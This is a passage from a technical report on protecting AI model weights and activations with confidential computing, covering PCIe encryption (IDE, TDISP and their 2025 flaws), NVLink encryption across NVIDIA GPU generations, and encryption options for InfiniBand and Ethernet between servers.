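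1. The NVIDIA driver, running inside the virtual machine, reads the weights from private memory.
2. The driver encrypts them with AES-GCM and writes the ciphertext and its authentication tag to the bounce buffer. The host software can read this buffer but does not have the key.
3. The driver sends the GPU a protected command that gives the location of the ciphertext.
4. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the weights into a region of GPU memory that the host cannot read.

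To return an answer, the GPU's copy engine encrypts the chosen tokens and writes them to the buffer. The driver then checks the tokens and decrypts them into private memory. This method works on any PCIe link because the driver and the GPU do all the encryption.

The disadvantage is the extra copy. To load 17.5 GB of weights, one GPU's share of the example model, the processor reads 17.5 GB and writes 17.5 GB of ciphertext, which the GPU then reads. Memory traffic could rise from 17.5 GB to as much as 52.5 GB, depending on how much stays in the processor's cache. The processor's cores also spend time on encryption.

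Some programs need changes to run under confidential computing. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, normally lets a program register memory it has already allocated so that the GPU can access it in place. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) lists both this function and direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory as incompatible with confidential computing.

According to the same notes, if an H100 copy engine runs out of unused nonces for its key, its transfers fail and the application can crash. Changing the key avoids this, but that release could not change keys during a session on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. In Protected PCIe mode, users had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

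### Encrypting the wire with IDE

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves the encryption into the PCIe hardware at each end of a connection. The sender protects each packet with AES-GCM, and the receiver checks it for changes and replays.

Many GPU servers have a PCIe switch between the processor and the GPUs, and IDE offers two ways to encrypt traffic that passes through it. *Link IDE* encrypts each hop separately, so the switch handles plaintext. *Selective IDE* encrypts traffic end to end between the processor's PCIe port and the GPU, and the switch forwards the ciphertext unchanged.

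Link IDE has one advantage against hidden hardware. Solomon points out that two devices expecting a direct connection will fail to set up the encrypted link if someone has inserted a malicious switch between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that Selective IDE needs a switch that can pass IDE traffic through.

*PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) explains that Linux leaves key installation to a trusted security manager because the operator would know any keys installed by the host's operating system. The manager is firmware on a separate security processor on AMD systems, and software in a protected mode of the main processor on Intel systems. The manager and the device agree on keys over an SPDM session, and Linux only carries their messages. A confidential virtual machine can later request attestation of the device from the manager, which would be pointless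 if the host had chosen the keys.

IDE can also protect servers that don't run confidential virtual machines. An operator that trusts its own software but not everyone in the building could use IDE to stop an interposer from recording PCIe traffic.

### Admitting a device with TDISP

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls whether a device may enter the protected area, or trusted execution environment (TEE), of a confidential virtual machine. The protocol works with device interfaces, each of which can be a whole GPU or a virtual function, which is a part of a device that the operator can assign separately.

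The interface passes through these states:

| State | What happens | Access to private memory |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host sets up the interface | No |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The device freezes its security settings so the virtual machine can check them | No |
| RUN | The virtual machine has accepted the interface | Yes |
| ERROR | The device has detected tampering or another fault | No |

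The locked state prevents the host from showing safe settings to the virtual machine and then changing them after the check. While the interface is locked, the virtual machine collects a report on it and can check the device's identity and firmware. If the results are acceptable, the virtual machine asks the security manager to start the interface. The host also carries these requests, but according to the Linux kernel (2025) commit notes, the host's kernel "must not care" about their contents, because the virtual machine does not trust it.

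Once the interface is in the RUN state, the GPU can request the weights directly from private memory. The IOMMU first checks that the page belongs to the right virtual machine. On Intel systems, the trusted security manager controls the translation tables for these requests, so the hypervisor cannot redirect them. The memory controller decrypts the weights, the processor's PCIe port encrypts them again with the IDE key, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. This removes the need for an extra copy in shared memory.

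The processor also has to send commands to the GPU's control registers, which appear to programs as ordinary memory addresses. A hypervisor that controlled where these addresses lead could make the virtual machine write secrets into the host's memory instead of the GPU. Intel's design therefore also places these addresses in the virtual machine's protected page tables.

Direct access requires more trust in the GPU. With a bounce buffer, the GPU can read only the data that the virtual machine puts there. In the RUN state, it can read private memory, so malicious GPU firmware could steal data that the virtual machine never sent. Direct access mainly improves speed and compatibility, since bounce buffers already keep the hypervisor and a wiretapper from reading the data.

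### An attack that each would miss

IDE protects traffic on the link, while TDISP controls who may use the device. If an operator turns on IDE for a GPU in its normal mode but doesn't use TDISP, a malicious hypervisor can map the GPU's memory into its own address space and read the model weights. The processor's port encrypts the hypervisor's request, the GPU replies over the encrypted link, and the port decrypts the reply for the hypervisor. Every packet passes IDE's checks because the hypervisor is using the link normally.

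TDISP also covers securing the PCIe path, normally with selective IDE, because its access rules alone don't protect data in transit. If a server enforced those rules over a plaintext link, the hypervisor could not reach the GPU's protected memory once the virtual machine had checked and accepted the GPU, but a technician with an interposer could still record all the traffic on the link. The GPU would report no tampering, because the recording would not change any of its settings.

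### The IDE flaws of December 2025

Three flaws in IDE, found by four Intel employees, became public in December 2025. The flaws are in the specification, so even a chip that follows it can be vulnerable. The attacks exploit late or out-of-order packets and do not break AES-GCM.

PCIe lets some packets overtake others to avoid delays. IDE therefore counts writes, read requests and replies separately, and needs additional checks to detect overtaking that PCIe forbids.

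**CVE-2025-9612**, which The Hacker News (2025) calls Forbidden IDE Reordering, is a missing check at the receiving port, which may then accept packets in a forbidden order. Suppose the GPU writes a result to the processor's memory, and the processor then checks whether the GPU has finished. The GPU's reply must not arrive before the write. An attacker with an interposer could hold back the write and let the reply through. The processor would then read the memory's old contents, even though both packets were genuine.

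**CVE-2025-9613**, or Completion Timeout Redirection, concerns the number that matches a reply to its request. PCIe calls this number a tag, but it is unrelated to the authentication tag. If the reply to a read request takes too long, the device stops waiting and can reuse the number for a new request. If the old reply then arrives, the device may accept it as the answer to the new request, as Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) explains. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) warns that the reply could also reach the wrong security context, which would threaten confidentiality as well as integrity.

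**CVE-2025-9614** (Delayed Posted Redirection) can arise when an operator moves a device from one virtual machine to another. The device should clear out old packets and change its keys, but the specification did not explain this fully enough, so a write left over from the first virtual machine could take effect in the second. This is the most relevant flaw for clusters that reassign GPUs between tenants.

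Exploiting the IDE flaws requires physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025). AMD rates the severity of each flaw at 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attack is complex and requires high privileges. But IDE is meant to stop people with this kind of access, so the low rating should do little to reassure a tenant who distrusts the operator.

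The CERT notice lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. It had no answer from 19 of the 25 organisations listed, including Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU cloud provider CoreWeave. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* identifies the affected products as certain Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 processors, the same families that support trusted devices.

PCI-SIG issued a correction to the PCIe 6.0 specification and drafted a change to how IDE handles reordering, for inclusion in versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply the change to PCIe 5 systems. Operators have to install the resulting firmware updates, which may be their only warning of a problem, since IDE runs below the operating system and programs may not detect stale data.

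### What works in late 2026

Direct access needs support from the processor, the GPU, any switch between them, the operating systems of the host and the virtual machine, and the GPU driver. The specifications and much of the hardware are ready, but the software is behind.

Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and its current architecture specification dates from June 2025 (Intel, 2025). In *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6*, an Intel employee posting as AnandP confirmed that many Xeon 6 processors contain the hardware and expected operating systems and devices to add support later in 2025. Microsoft promised support in future Azure machines.

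Linux support took longer. Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, submitted code for TDX Connect in March, aiming for Linux 7.1 but calling that target "quite aggressive". The code covered only link encryption, which has to come before trusted device assignment. It relied on a component that Linux did not gain until the 7.2 development cycle in June. The kernel log for this part of the code shows no TDX Connect link encryption by 18 August 2026.

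AMD is further ahead with its version, SEV-TIO. An earlier patch set by Kardashevskiy, *Secure VFIO, TDISP, SEV TIO*, was already written for AMD's Turin processors, sold as EPYC 9005. Linux gained link encryption for SEV-TIO in version 6.19. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, describes a four-phase plan for the rest:

1. Encrypt the PCIe link.
2. Let the virtual machine lock and accept a device.
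3. Enable direct access to private memory and protected access to the device's registers.
4. Add the device's certificates and measurements.

Kardashevskiy submitted code for the second phase in February 2026. The code also stops Linux from forcing accepted devices to use bounce buffers. But the main Linux file that manages trusted PCIe devices did not change between November 2025 and the fifth test release of Linux 7.2. That version contained the host's groundwork for TDISP but apparently not the virtual machine's controls for accepting a device. The order of the phases matters for security because a virtual machine should check a device's certificates and measurements before accepting it.

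Arm's support is at an earlier stage. Kumar K.V, in *coco/TSM*, was still asking other developers for comments on similar code in April 2026.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access through IDE and TDISP as a way to connect Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. But Intel's announcement mentions only a plan for Blackwell, and Gu and colleagues found the feature disabled or unavailable on their H100 server. NVIDIA's August 2025 software supported the B200 in confidential mode at full release quality, but it used a bounce buffer.

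| Technology | Specified | Present in silicon | Supported in released software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce buffers | Yes | H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, with Intel TDX or AMD SEV processors | Yes |
| Intel TDX Connect | Yes | Many Xeon 6 processors | Not in mainline Linux by mid-August 2026 |
| AMD SEV-TIO | Yes | EPYC 9005 processors | Link encryption since Linux 6.19; no complete path for direct access in the 7.2 test release |
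| Direct access to Blackwell GPUs | Yes, through IDE and TDISP | NVIDIA describes the capability | The August 2025 release used bounce buffers |

A cloud provider can add unfinished code to its own copy of Linux, so it may offer direct access before mainline Linux, the version that the developers publish for everyone, supports it. NVIDIA's August 2025 release required a modified kernel for Intel hosts. Without direct access, tenants who want a protected PCIe link to an NVIDIA GPU have to rely on bounce buffers.

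NVIDIA's newest racks rely less on PCIe. In Vera Rubin NVL72, the processors connect to the GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a version of NVLink, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Protection for that connection depends on NVIDIA's own link instead of PCIe's IDE encryption and TDISP. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the design encrypts data travelling between processors and GPUs. Both are descriptions of the product rather than security tests.

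## Protecting NVLink and other links between accelerators

Most of a large model's traffic goes between GPUs. In the example model, each of the eight GPUs sends about 4.6 MB over NVLink for every token, while only a few bytes per token return to the processor over PCIe. IDE and TDISP are PCIe standards, so they don't protect traffic over NVLink, which is NVIDIA's own technology. NVIDIA has described three designs for protecting NVLink traffic in its eight-GPU servers and a fourth for whole racks. They differ in where the encryption happens, how many GPUs they cover and whether the tenant has to trust the switches.

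### Hopper's copy engines

Hopper's standard confidential mode treats NVLink as untrusted, so NVIDIA used the GPUs' copy engines to encrypt data sent over it. A copy engine moves blocks of memory while the GPU's processing cores do other work. One copy engine encrypted the data before it left the sending GPU, and another decrypted it at the destination.

This is end-to-end encryption, so a compromised NVSwitch would expose only ciphertext. But GPUs don't normally need a copy engine to communicate during a calculation. A program on one GPU can read a value directly from another GPU's memory and add it to a running total. When the copy engine does the encryption, the program has to collect its results into a block, hand it over and wait for the other GPU to decrypt it.

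In the example model, each token needs 160 all-reduces. A ring all-reduce among eight GPUs takes 14 steps, so each GPU would send 2,240 encrypted blocks to produce one token. If the server were answering a single request, each block would hold only 2 KB. With blocks this small, the fixed delay of each handover matters more than encryption speed.

As of August 2025, tenants could not use this design to run a model across several GPUs. NVIDIA limited Hopper's standard confidential mode to one GPU per virtual machine and listed direct communication between GPUs as unsupported. The same release let several confidential virtual machines share a server, each with its own GPU. This arrangement suits small models, but the example model's 140 GB of weights would not fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory.

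### Protected PCIe mode

In Protected PCIe mode, GPUs exchange plaintext over NVLink without using the copy engines. Data travelling between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers.

To compensate, the operator assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to one confidential virtual machine. This keeps other tenants' GPUs off the switches and lets the tenant's virtual machine control the switches. NVIDIA released the mode for general use on H100 and H200 servers with version 570 of its driver, and extended attestation to cover the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

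Someone who can tap the circuit board can still read the traffic. For a 4,000-token prompt to the example model, that traffic would be about 18 GB of activations from each GPU. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data but argues that equipment to decode NVLink would be hard to obtain.

In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Protected PCIe leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. They also write that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but that general statement cannot apply to this mode. A customer should check which mode a provider uses, because "confidential computing on eight GPUs" could mean plaintext NVLink on Hopper or encrypted NVLink on Blackwell.

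Protected PCIe also works only in air-cooled servers, and it restricts software. Programs have to use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collectives, and cannot use CUDA's usual method for sharing GPU memory between separate programs. Software that manages its own GPU transfers may need changes, despite the heading "No Code Changes" in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

### Blackwell's encryption hardware

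Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in dedicated hardware. This hardware runs nearly as fast as the link itself, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. GPU programs should therefore still be able to read each other's memory directly, without handing blocks to a copy engine. The encrypted mode covers up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine.

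Encryption matters more on these servers because the tenant has less control over the switches. Yin and Wang found that the host software on a B300 server still sets the routes through the NVSwitches. If the links are unencrypted, a dishonest operator might use this to send a tenant's activations to a GPU outside the tenant's group. If the GPUs encrypt end to end, that GPU would have no key to decrypt the data.

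Confidential containers run each workload inside a small confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the operator has to put every GPU in the server into confidential mode and assign all of them to one virtual machine. In that setup, NVLink encryption protects a single tenant from the operator and from physical attackers. Encryption could in principle also let two tenants with four GPUs each use the same switches more safely, but NVIDIA does not allow this for confidential containers.

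### From announcement to a working driver

NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024. According to a user in a forum thread, a product brief promised encrypted NVLink transfers with no loss of performance. Software that could do this arrived much later.

In August 2025, two NVIDIA documents contradicted each other about multi-GPU mode on Blackwell. The white paper listed it among the modes NVIDIA "currently supports", but the release notes for that month's software listed a limit of one B200 per confidential virtual machine, which they described as temporary.

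In the forum thread, a user who started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs reported that NVLink did not show up. Someone apparently on NVIDIA's staff replied that encryption for the B200 would come in an upcoming release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with "full NVLink encryption" on driver version 590. The posts are undated.

The missing NVLink was inconvenient, but the user noticed at once that something was wrong. A silent fallback to plaintext would have been more dangerous, because the model would have run normally and the tenant might never have known that its traffic was exposed.

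Corvex, a GPU cloud company, said it completed a production deployment on B200 servers on 3 March 2026, almost two years after NVIDIA announced Blackwell. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) describes encrypted communication between GPUs together with Intel's TDX. This is the company's own account rather than an outside test, but it is consistent with version 7.1 of NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*, which lists a multi-GPU mode for the B200 with either AMD or Intel processors.

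Version 1.1.0 of NVIDIA's confidential-container software added single-GPU and multi-GPU modes for the newer B300, according to its *Release Notes*. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a limit of eight GPUs with NVLink encryption for both the B200 and the B300, and describes tests of a B300 server on driver version 595.

### Keys, packets and replays

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVIDIA's use of AES-GCM and message counters only in general terms, with examples from PCIe and bounce buffers. They do not specify which devices share an NVLink key, the layout of an encrypted NVLink packet or where its counter is kept. The forum user also asked for detailed documentation of NVLink encryption, but the replies did not point to any.

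These details affect what the encryption protects. NVIDIA could distribute the keys in several ways:

| Possible arrangement | Keys for 8 GPUs | Keys for 72 GPUs | Who could read a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole group | 1 | 1 | Any GPU in the group |
| One key for each pair of GPUs | 28 | 2,556 | The two GPUs |
| One key for each cable to a switch | At least 8 | At least 72 | The two GPUs and the switches between them |

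A key for each cable would be hop-by-hop encryption, so the tenant would need to attest the switches too.

A group key is simple, but the GPUs would have to avoid repeating each other's nonces, for example by including a device number in each nonce. The key would also reach its data limit sooner. Each Vera Rubin GPU can send about 1.8 TB/s over NVLink, half of its advertised two-way speed. If 72 GPUs sent at that rate under a single key, they would reach the French agency's limit of 2⁵⁹ blocks in about 20 hours. Training runs can last for weeks, so the GPUs would need to change keys without stopping work, which NVIDIA's August 2025 software did not support on Blackwell. Using a separate key for each pair of GPUs would spread the traffic over many keys, so each would last much longer.

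NVIDIA's usual counter method for replay protection needs messages to arrive in order. But GPUs in these servers often have several routes to each other through different switches, so a later packet could overtake an earlier one. The GPUs could keep a separate counter for each route or include part of the count in every packet. NVIDIA's general description does not specify which method NVLink uses.

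A 16-byte authentication tag on each 256-byte packet would take up about 6% of the link's bandwidth. One tag could cover several packets to reduce this overhead, but the receiver would then have to hold all of them until it could check the tag.

None of this is evidence of a flaw. AES-GCM can protect a link this fast if the designers handle keys and counters correctly. But without a published design, outside researchers have to work out those details from the hardware and software, as Gu and colleagues did for parts of the H100.

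### Vera Rubin and the 72-GPU rack

NVIDIA announced confidential computing for the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at the CES trade show in January 2026. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin selling the racks in the second half of the year.

NVIDIA says the platform encrypts traffic between GPUs over NVLink, and traffic between CPUs and GPUs or between two CPUs over NVLink-C2C. Other devices connect over PCIe with IDE and TDISP.

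StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) and VentureBeat both reported that the Vera Rubin design encrypts "every bus". Both were describing an announced product, and neither based the claim on a security test.

Protecting a rack is harder than protecting a server, because no single machine controls all the GPUs. In an eight-GPU Blackwell server, one virtual machine contains the driver for every GPU and could coordinate their keys. A Vera Rubin rack spreads its 72 GPUs over 18 trays that start up separately, each with two CPUs and four GPUs. Some trusted component has to confirm that GPUs in different trays belong to the same tenant before they share keys. If the operator's management software made that decision alone, a dishonest operator could add its own GPU to the group. NVIDIA's platform description does not explain how the trays form a group.

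The rack's NVLink switches can add up values during an all-reduce, but they would need the keys to do this with encrypted data. NVIDIA describes rack-wide encryption and in-switch addition in the same article but does not explain whether a tenant can use both at once.

If the switches handle plaintext, the customer has to verify them. NVIDIA's list of what attestation covers includes processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers. It does not name the switches, although "firmware" might include switch firmware. NVIDIA also designed the rack so that technicians can replace a switch tray or update its software while a job continues. An attestation at the start of the job would not cover a switch installed later.

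The Vera Rubin hardware is in use. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported the start of production, and NVIDIA (2026) published training benchmarks from Vera Rubin racks on 16 November. The benchmarks do not show that customers can turn on the confidential mode.

The general release of the rack-wide mode remains unconfirmed in early December 2026. NVIDIA's product page describes the 72-GPU security domain in the present tense but refers readers to a separate list for supported configurations. The GPU list for confidential containers includes eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers but no NVL72 rack. Containers are only one way to deploy confidential computing, so the rack may be supported in other deployments. Tech Edition names CoreWeave, Lambda, Microsoft Azure and other cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but they could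 be using it on Hopper or Blackwell.

The product page and platform description don't make clear whether tenants can share a rack. NVIDIA writes that the design protects a customer's data from other tenants and from the cloud provider, but those other tenants could be on different racks. The "unified security domain" on the product page spans all 72 GPUs, which most naturally describes a rack with one tenant. An operator might be able to divide the rack with NVLink partitions and give each partition its own keys, but neither document describes such a configuration.

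A newer option, Confidential Bare Metal, is clearly meant for machines with one tenant. NVIDIA introduced it on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets frontier model developers run their models on a cloud provider's dedicated servers. The tenant controls the host software as well as the workload. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure owner is outside the trusted area while a workload runs, but the tenant's own administrators are inside it. This could suit an AI company that rents whole racks, though a stolen administrator account would be more dangerous than with a confidential virtual machine.

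### GB200 and GB300 racks

The previous generation of racks pairs Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's older Grace processor. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as "Supported" for the newer Vera processor and "NA" for Grace. It also says that many of today's largest AI deployments use Blackwell racks, so this difference affects a lot of existing hardware.

The server maker Supermicro nevertheless markets the GB300 NVL72 for confidential computing. Its *Secure AI* describes protected environments "integrated directly into the NVIDIA Blackwell architecture", a phrase that may refer only to the GPU. A Blackwell GPU can have working encryption circuits even if the processor next to it cannot run a confidential virtual machine.

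Encrypting NVLink alone could still help an operator worried about taps on the rack's cables, but it would protect much less against the operator's own host software. Without a protected area on the Grace processor, that software could read prompts and weights in ordinary memory before they reached the GPUs. It might also be able to interfere with the driver that sets up the GPUs' keys.

NVIDIA's GB300 release notes list NVLink partitions, which add no encryption. The rack could still have encryption, but the entry for Grace makes protection equivalent to Vera Rubin's unlikely. A customer who wants that protection should ask the provider for attestation evidence that covers the processor, the GPUs and the links.

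### UALink and other vendors' links

UALink is an open standard for connecting accelerators, backed by AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others as an alternative to NVLink. Version 1.0 of the specification, published in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one group. It includes a security feature called UALinkSec, which encrypts and authenticates traffic and is meant to work with confidential virtual machines. The specification does not show which chips implement UALinkSec or which operators turn it on.

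AMD's eight-GPU MI300X servers use the company's own link, Infinity Fabric, to connect every GPU directly to the other seven, without a switch. Encrypting each connection separately would provide end-to-end encryption, because no other device is on the path. AMD designed its Helios racks to connect 72 GPUs by carrying UALink traffic over Ethernet switches. In those racks, encrypting each cable separately would leave the data readable inside the switches.

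Google's TPU accelerators usually connect in a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. Many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips connect in a similar way over NeuronLink. Each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so a message to a distant chip passes through others. With hop-by-hop encryption, every chip along the route would handle plaintext. That is acceptable if one tenant has all of them, but it would be a serious weakness if the route crossed another tenant's chips.

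Larger TPU groups also use optical switches, which redirect light with small mirrors. These switches do not read packets, so they do not need encryption keys. But the operator decides where the mirrors point, so chips that encrypt their traffic would still need to verify each other's identity before sending data.

These layouts show where encryption would be needed, but not whether the vendors provide it. A tenant would need to know whether the link encrypts data, which devices hold the keys and whether attestation covers the encryption setting.

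### Support in December 2026

| System | GPUs in one protected group | Traffic between accelerators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard confidential mode | 1 | Unsupported between GPUs | Released; limits as of August 2025 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 switches | Plaintext | Released with driver 570 |
| B200 server | Up to 8 | Encrypted | One GPU only in August 2025; Corvex reported production use of encrypted links in March 2026 |
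| B300 server | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Supported in 2026; NVIDIA tested it with driver 595 |
| GB200 and GB300 racks | No confirmed rack-wide group | Partitions; encryption unconfirmed | NVIDIA lists confidential computing as "NA" for the Grace processor |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Announced January 2026; hardware in use by November; release of the confidential mode unconfirmed |
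| UALink 1.0 | Depends on the product; the standard allows groups of up to 1,024 | The standard includes encryption | Specified April 2025; support in products not established |
| Infinity Fabric, Google's TPU links and NeuronLink | Not established | Not established | Links in use; encryption not established either way |

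## Protecting InfiniBand and Ethernet between servers

In NVIDIA's current servers, NVLink encryption covers at most eight GPUs. Data that leaves the server crosses InfiniBand or Ethernet and needs separate protection. InfiniBand has no built-in encryption. Ethernet offers several kinds, and recent network cards can encrypt the traffic in hardware.

### What InfiniBand lacks

NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes access keys, sequence numbers and checksums, none of which hides the data or stops an attacker on the path from forging packets. NVIDIA presents this as a design choice and says that "complex cryptographic protocols to secure every byte" can reduce speed. That argument is weaker now that NVIDIA advertises full-speed encryption on cards that also run InfiniBand. A better reason to avoid end-to-end encryption is that switches that add up values in transit have to read them.

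The ConnectX-9, NVIDIA's network card for Vera Rubin systems, runs either InfiniBand or Ethernet at up to 800 Gb/s. NVIDIA's November 2025 datasheet, *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC*, lists hardware encryption for IPsec, TLS and PSP, which protect IP traffic. Native InfiniBand packets have a different format, so these protocols don't protect them. A server can send encrypted IP traffic over InfiniBand, but it gives up RDMA for that data.

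The nearest exception is MetroX-3 XC, a pair of appliances that join InfiniBand networks in two data centres up to 40 kilometres apart. NVIDIA's *General MetroX Deployment Guidelines* explain that each appliance wraps whole InfiniBand packets and sends them to the other in a RoCE session over Ethernet. Only some models encrypt this traffic, according to the *MetroX-3 XC TQ8400 User Manual*. NVIDIA rates the appliances at 100 Gb/s.

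The encryption starts and ends at the appliances, so packets travel in plaintext on the InfiniBand network at each site. NVIDIA's documentation describes no product that encrypts native InfiniBand payloads all the way from one server to another.

### Where to encrypt Ethernet traffic

**MACsec** encrypts the traffic on a single Ethernet cable. In Nokia's description, the operator gives both ends of the cable the same long-term secret. One end then generates a random session key, encrypts it with a key derived from that secret, and sends it to the other. The session key protects all data on the cable until a new key replaces it.

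With MACsec, someone who taps the cable can read little more than the two Ethernet addresses. But MACsec encrypts each hop separately, so every switch on the route decrypts the packet and can read all of it. MACsec also doesn't stop a tenant from injecting forged packets as in ReDMArk, because those packets enter through the tenant's own port and the switches encrypt them for the next cable like any others.

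NVIDIA lists MACsec hardware for the 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 (NVIDIA, 2025) and the ConnectX-8, but the ConnectX-9 datasheet does not mention it. A design presented at the Linux networking conference Netdev uses MACsec for RoCE on OCTEON cards, which contain their own processors. Software on the card builds the RoCE packets, and a hardware engine encrypts them on the way out.

**IPsec** encrypts traffic between two network addresses. Switches can forward the packets without the key. In the mode NVIDIA uses for RoCE, switches can read the network addresses, a number that identifies the key, and a sequence number. The queue pair number, memory address and memory key are encrypted, so an eavesdropper can no longer copy them.

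RoCE packets bypass the operating system's network software, so the card has to do all the IPsec work. According to NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload*, the BlueField-2, ConnectX-6 Dx, ConnectX-6 Lx and ConnectX-7 can do this with Linux 6.6 or later, and newer cards with encryption hardware should normally be able to too. NVIDIA warns that bandwidth may be limited on the BlueField-2 and ConnectX-6 Dx for applications that use 100 Gb/s or more.

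The same manual has two sample configurations, and the one for RoCE is weaker:

| Setting | Sample for virtual networks | Sample for RoCE |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | A different key for each direction | The same key for both directions |
| Sequence numbers | 64 bits | 32 bits |
| Replay window | 64 packets | None set |

The shared key is the most serious problem. In the RoCE sample, the fixed part of the AES-GCM nonce is also the same in both directions. If the two cards started counting packets from the same value, they would repeat nonces, and an eavesdropper could work out how to forge authentication tags.

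Linux checks for replays only if the configuration sets a replay window. A 32-bit sequence number would run out after about six minutes on a 400 Gb/s link that carries 4,096-byte packets. Copying the RoCE sample, which NVIDIA describes as minimal, into a production cluster would be a mistake. Operators can avoid these problems by using software that negotiates and replaces the keys automatically.

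The feature has also had bugs. In *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user running Linux 6.1 could not get IPsec to work for RoCE. Someone apparently on NVIDIA's staff replied that a driver bug had affected IPsec hardware and that Linux 6.15 contained the fix. A system could therefore meet the manual's minimum of Linux 6.6 and still have the bug. Operators can check the card's IPsec counters to see whether it is encrypting traffic.

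Who holds the IPsec keys depends on the setup. A tenant who rents a whole server may be able to install them from its own operating system. On the ConnectX-6 Dx, NVIDIA supports IPsec only when the hypervisor controls it. NVIDIA's *East-west Overlay Encryption* describes a third setup, in which IPsec runs on the BlueField card's own processor without involving the server. This protects tenants who have configured nothing, but whoever runs that processor has the keys, and in a rented cluster that is often the operator.

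**PSP** is a protocol from Google that gives each connection its own key. The receiving card calculates the key from a master key stored on the card and a number in the packet's header, so it doesn't need to store a key for each connection. Software on the receiving server gets the connection's key from the card and passes it to the sender over an already encrypted channel.

Switches can read the outer headers and any part of the original packet that the sender leaves in plaintext. The ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 both have PSP hardware, but the ConnectX-9 datasheet does not specify whether that hardware works with RDMA.

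Google also built an encrypted alternative to standard RDMA. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes a network card in Google's production data centres that encrypts remote memory access at the card's full speed of 100 Gb/s. The card doesn't maintain connections, and software handles tasks such as failure recovery. Encrypted remote memory access at full speed was therefore practical by 2020, but only with a different protocol and a custom card.

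**Ultra Ethernet** is an industry specification, first published in 2025, that replaces RoCE's transport protocol and includes a security layer called TSS. TSS organises keys by *secure domain*, a group of endpoints that share key material, which could greatly simplify key management. A cluster with 8,000 network cards would need about 32 million keys if every pair had its own, while one domain could cover a whole training job. However, if every member holds the domain's key, a compromised member could read the others' traffic.

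Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes a hardware engine for this layer. The host supplies the domain for each outgoing packet, and the receiving engine looks up the domain itself. If the engine cannot complete the security operation, it marks the packet for dropping. Rambus sells the engine as a design for chipmakers, so its existence does not show that any card on the market supports TSS.

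With **application encryption**, the two communicating programs hold the keys. The operator's switches and network cards carry the data only as ciphertext, but if the programs use RDMA, its headers and memory keys remain readable. The programs also lose much of RDMA's advantage. Taranov notes that even when the receiving program takes part in each transfer, the card cannot discard a forged packet, because only the processor can check the encryption. By the time the processor does so, the forged data has used up some of the connection's resources.

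TLS, the usual choice for applications, expects data in a single ordered stream. *Secure Message Transport (SMT)* (2026) calls TLS unfit for GPU networking because GPU programs send many chunks in parallel. SMT instead encrypts each message separately. For traffic between CPUs, it had 10–35% lower delay and 16–41% higher throughput than TLS. The paper lists GPU networking as a next step.

| Method | Who holds the keys | What a switch can read | Network cards |
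|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The devices at each end of a cable, including switches | Everything | ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8, up to 400 Gb/s |
| IPsec | The server's operating system, the hypervisor or the card's own computer | Network addresses, key identifier and sequence number | For RoCE: BlueField-2, ConnectX-6 Dx and Lx, and ConnectX-7 (up to 400 Gb/s); the ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 also have IPsec hardware |
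| PSP | The receiving card and the software at both ends | Outer headers and any part left in plaintext | ConnectX-8 (400 Gb/s) and ConnectX-9 (800 Gb/s); use with RDMA unconfirmed |
| Ultra Ethernet TSS | Members of the secure domain | Headers needed for delivery | No card confirmed |
| Application encryption | The two programs | All network headers, including RDMA's if the programs use it | Any |

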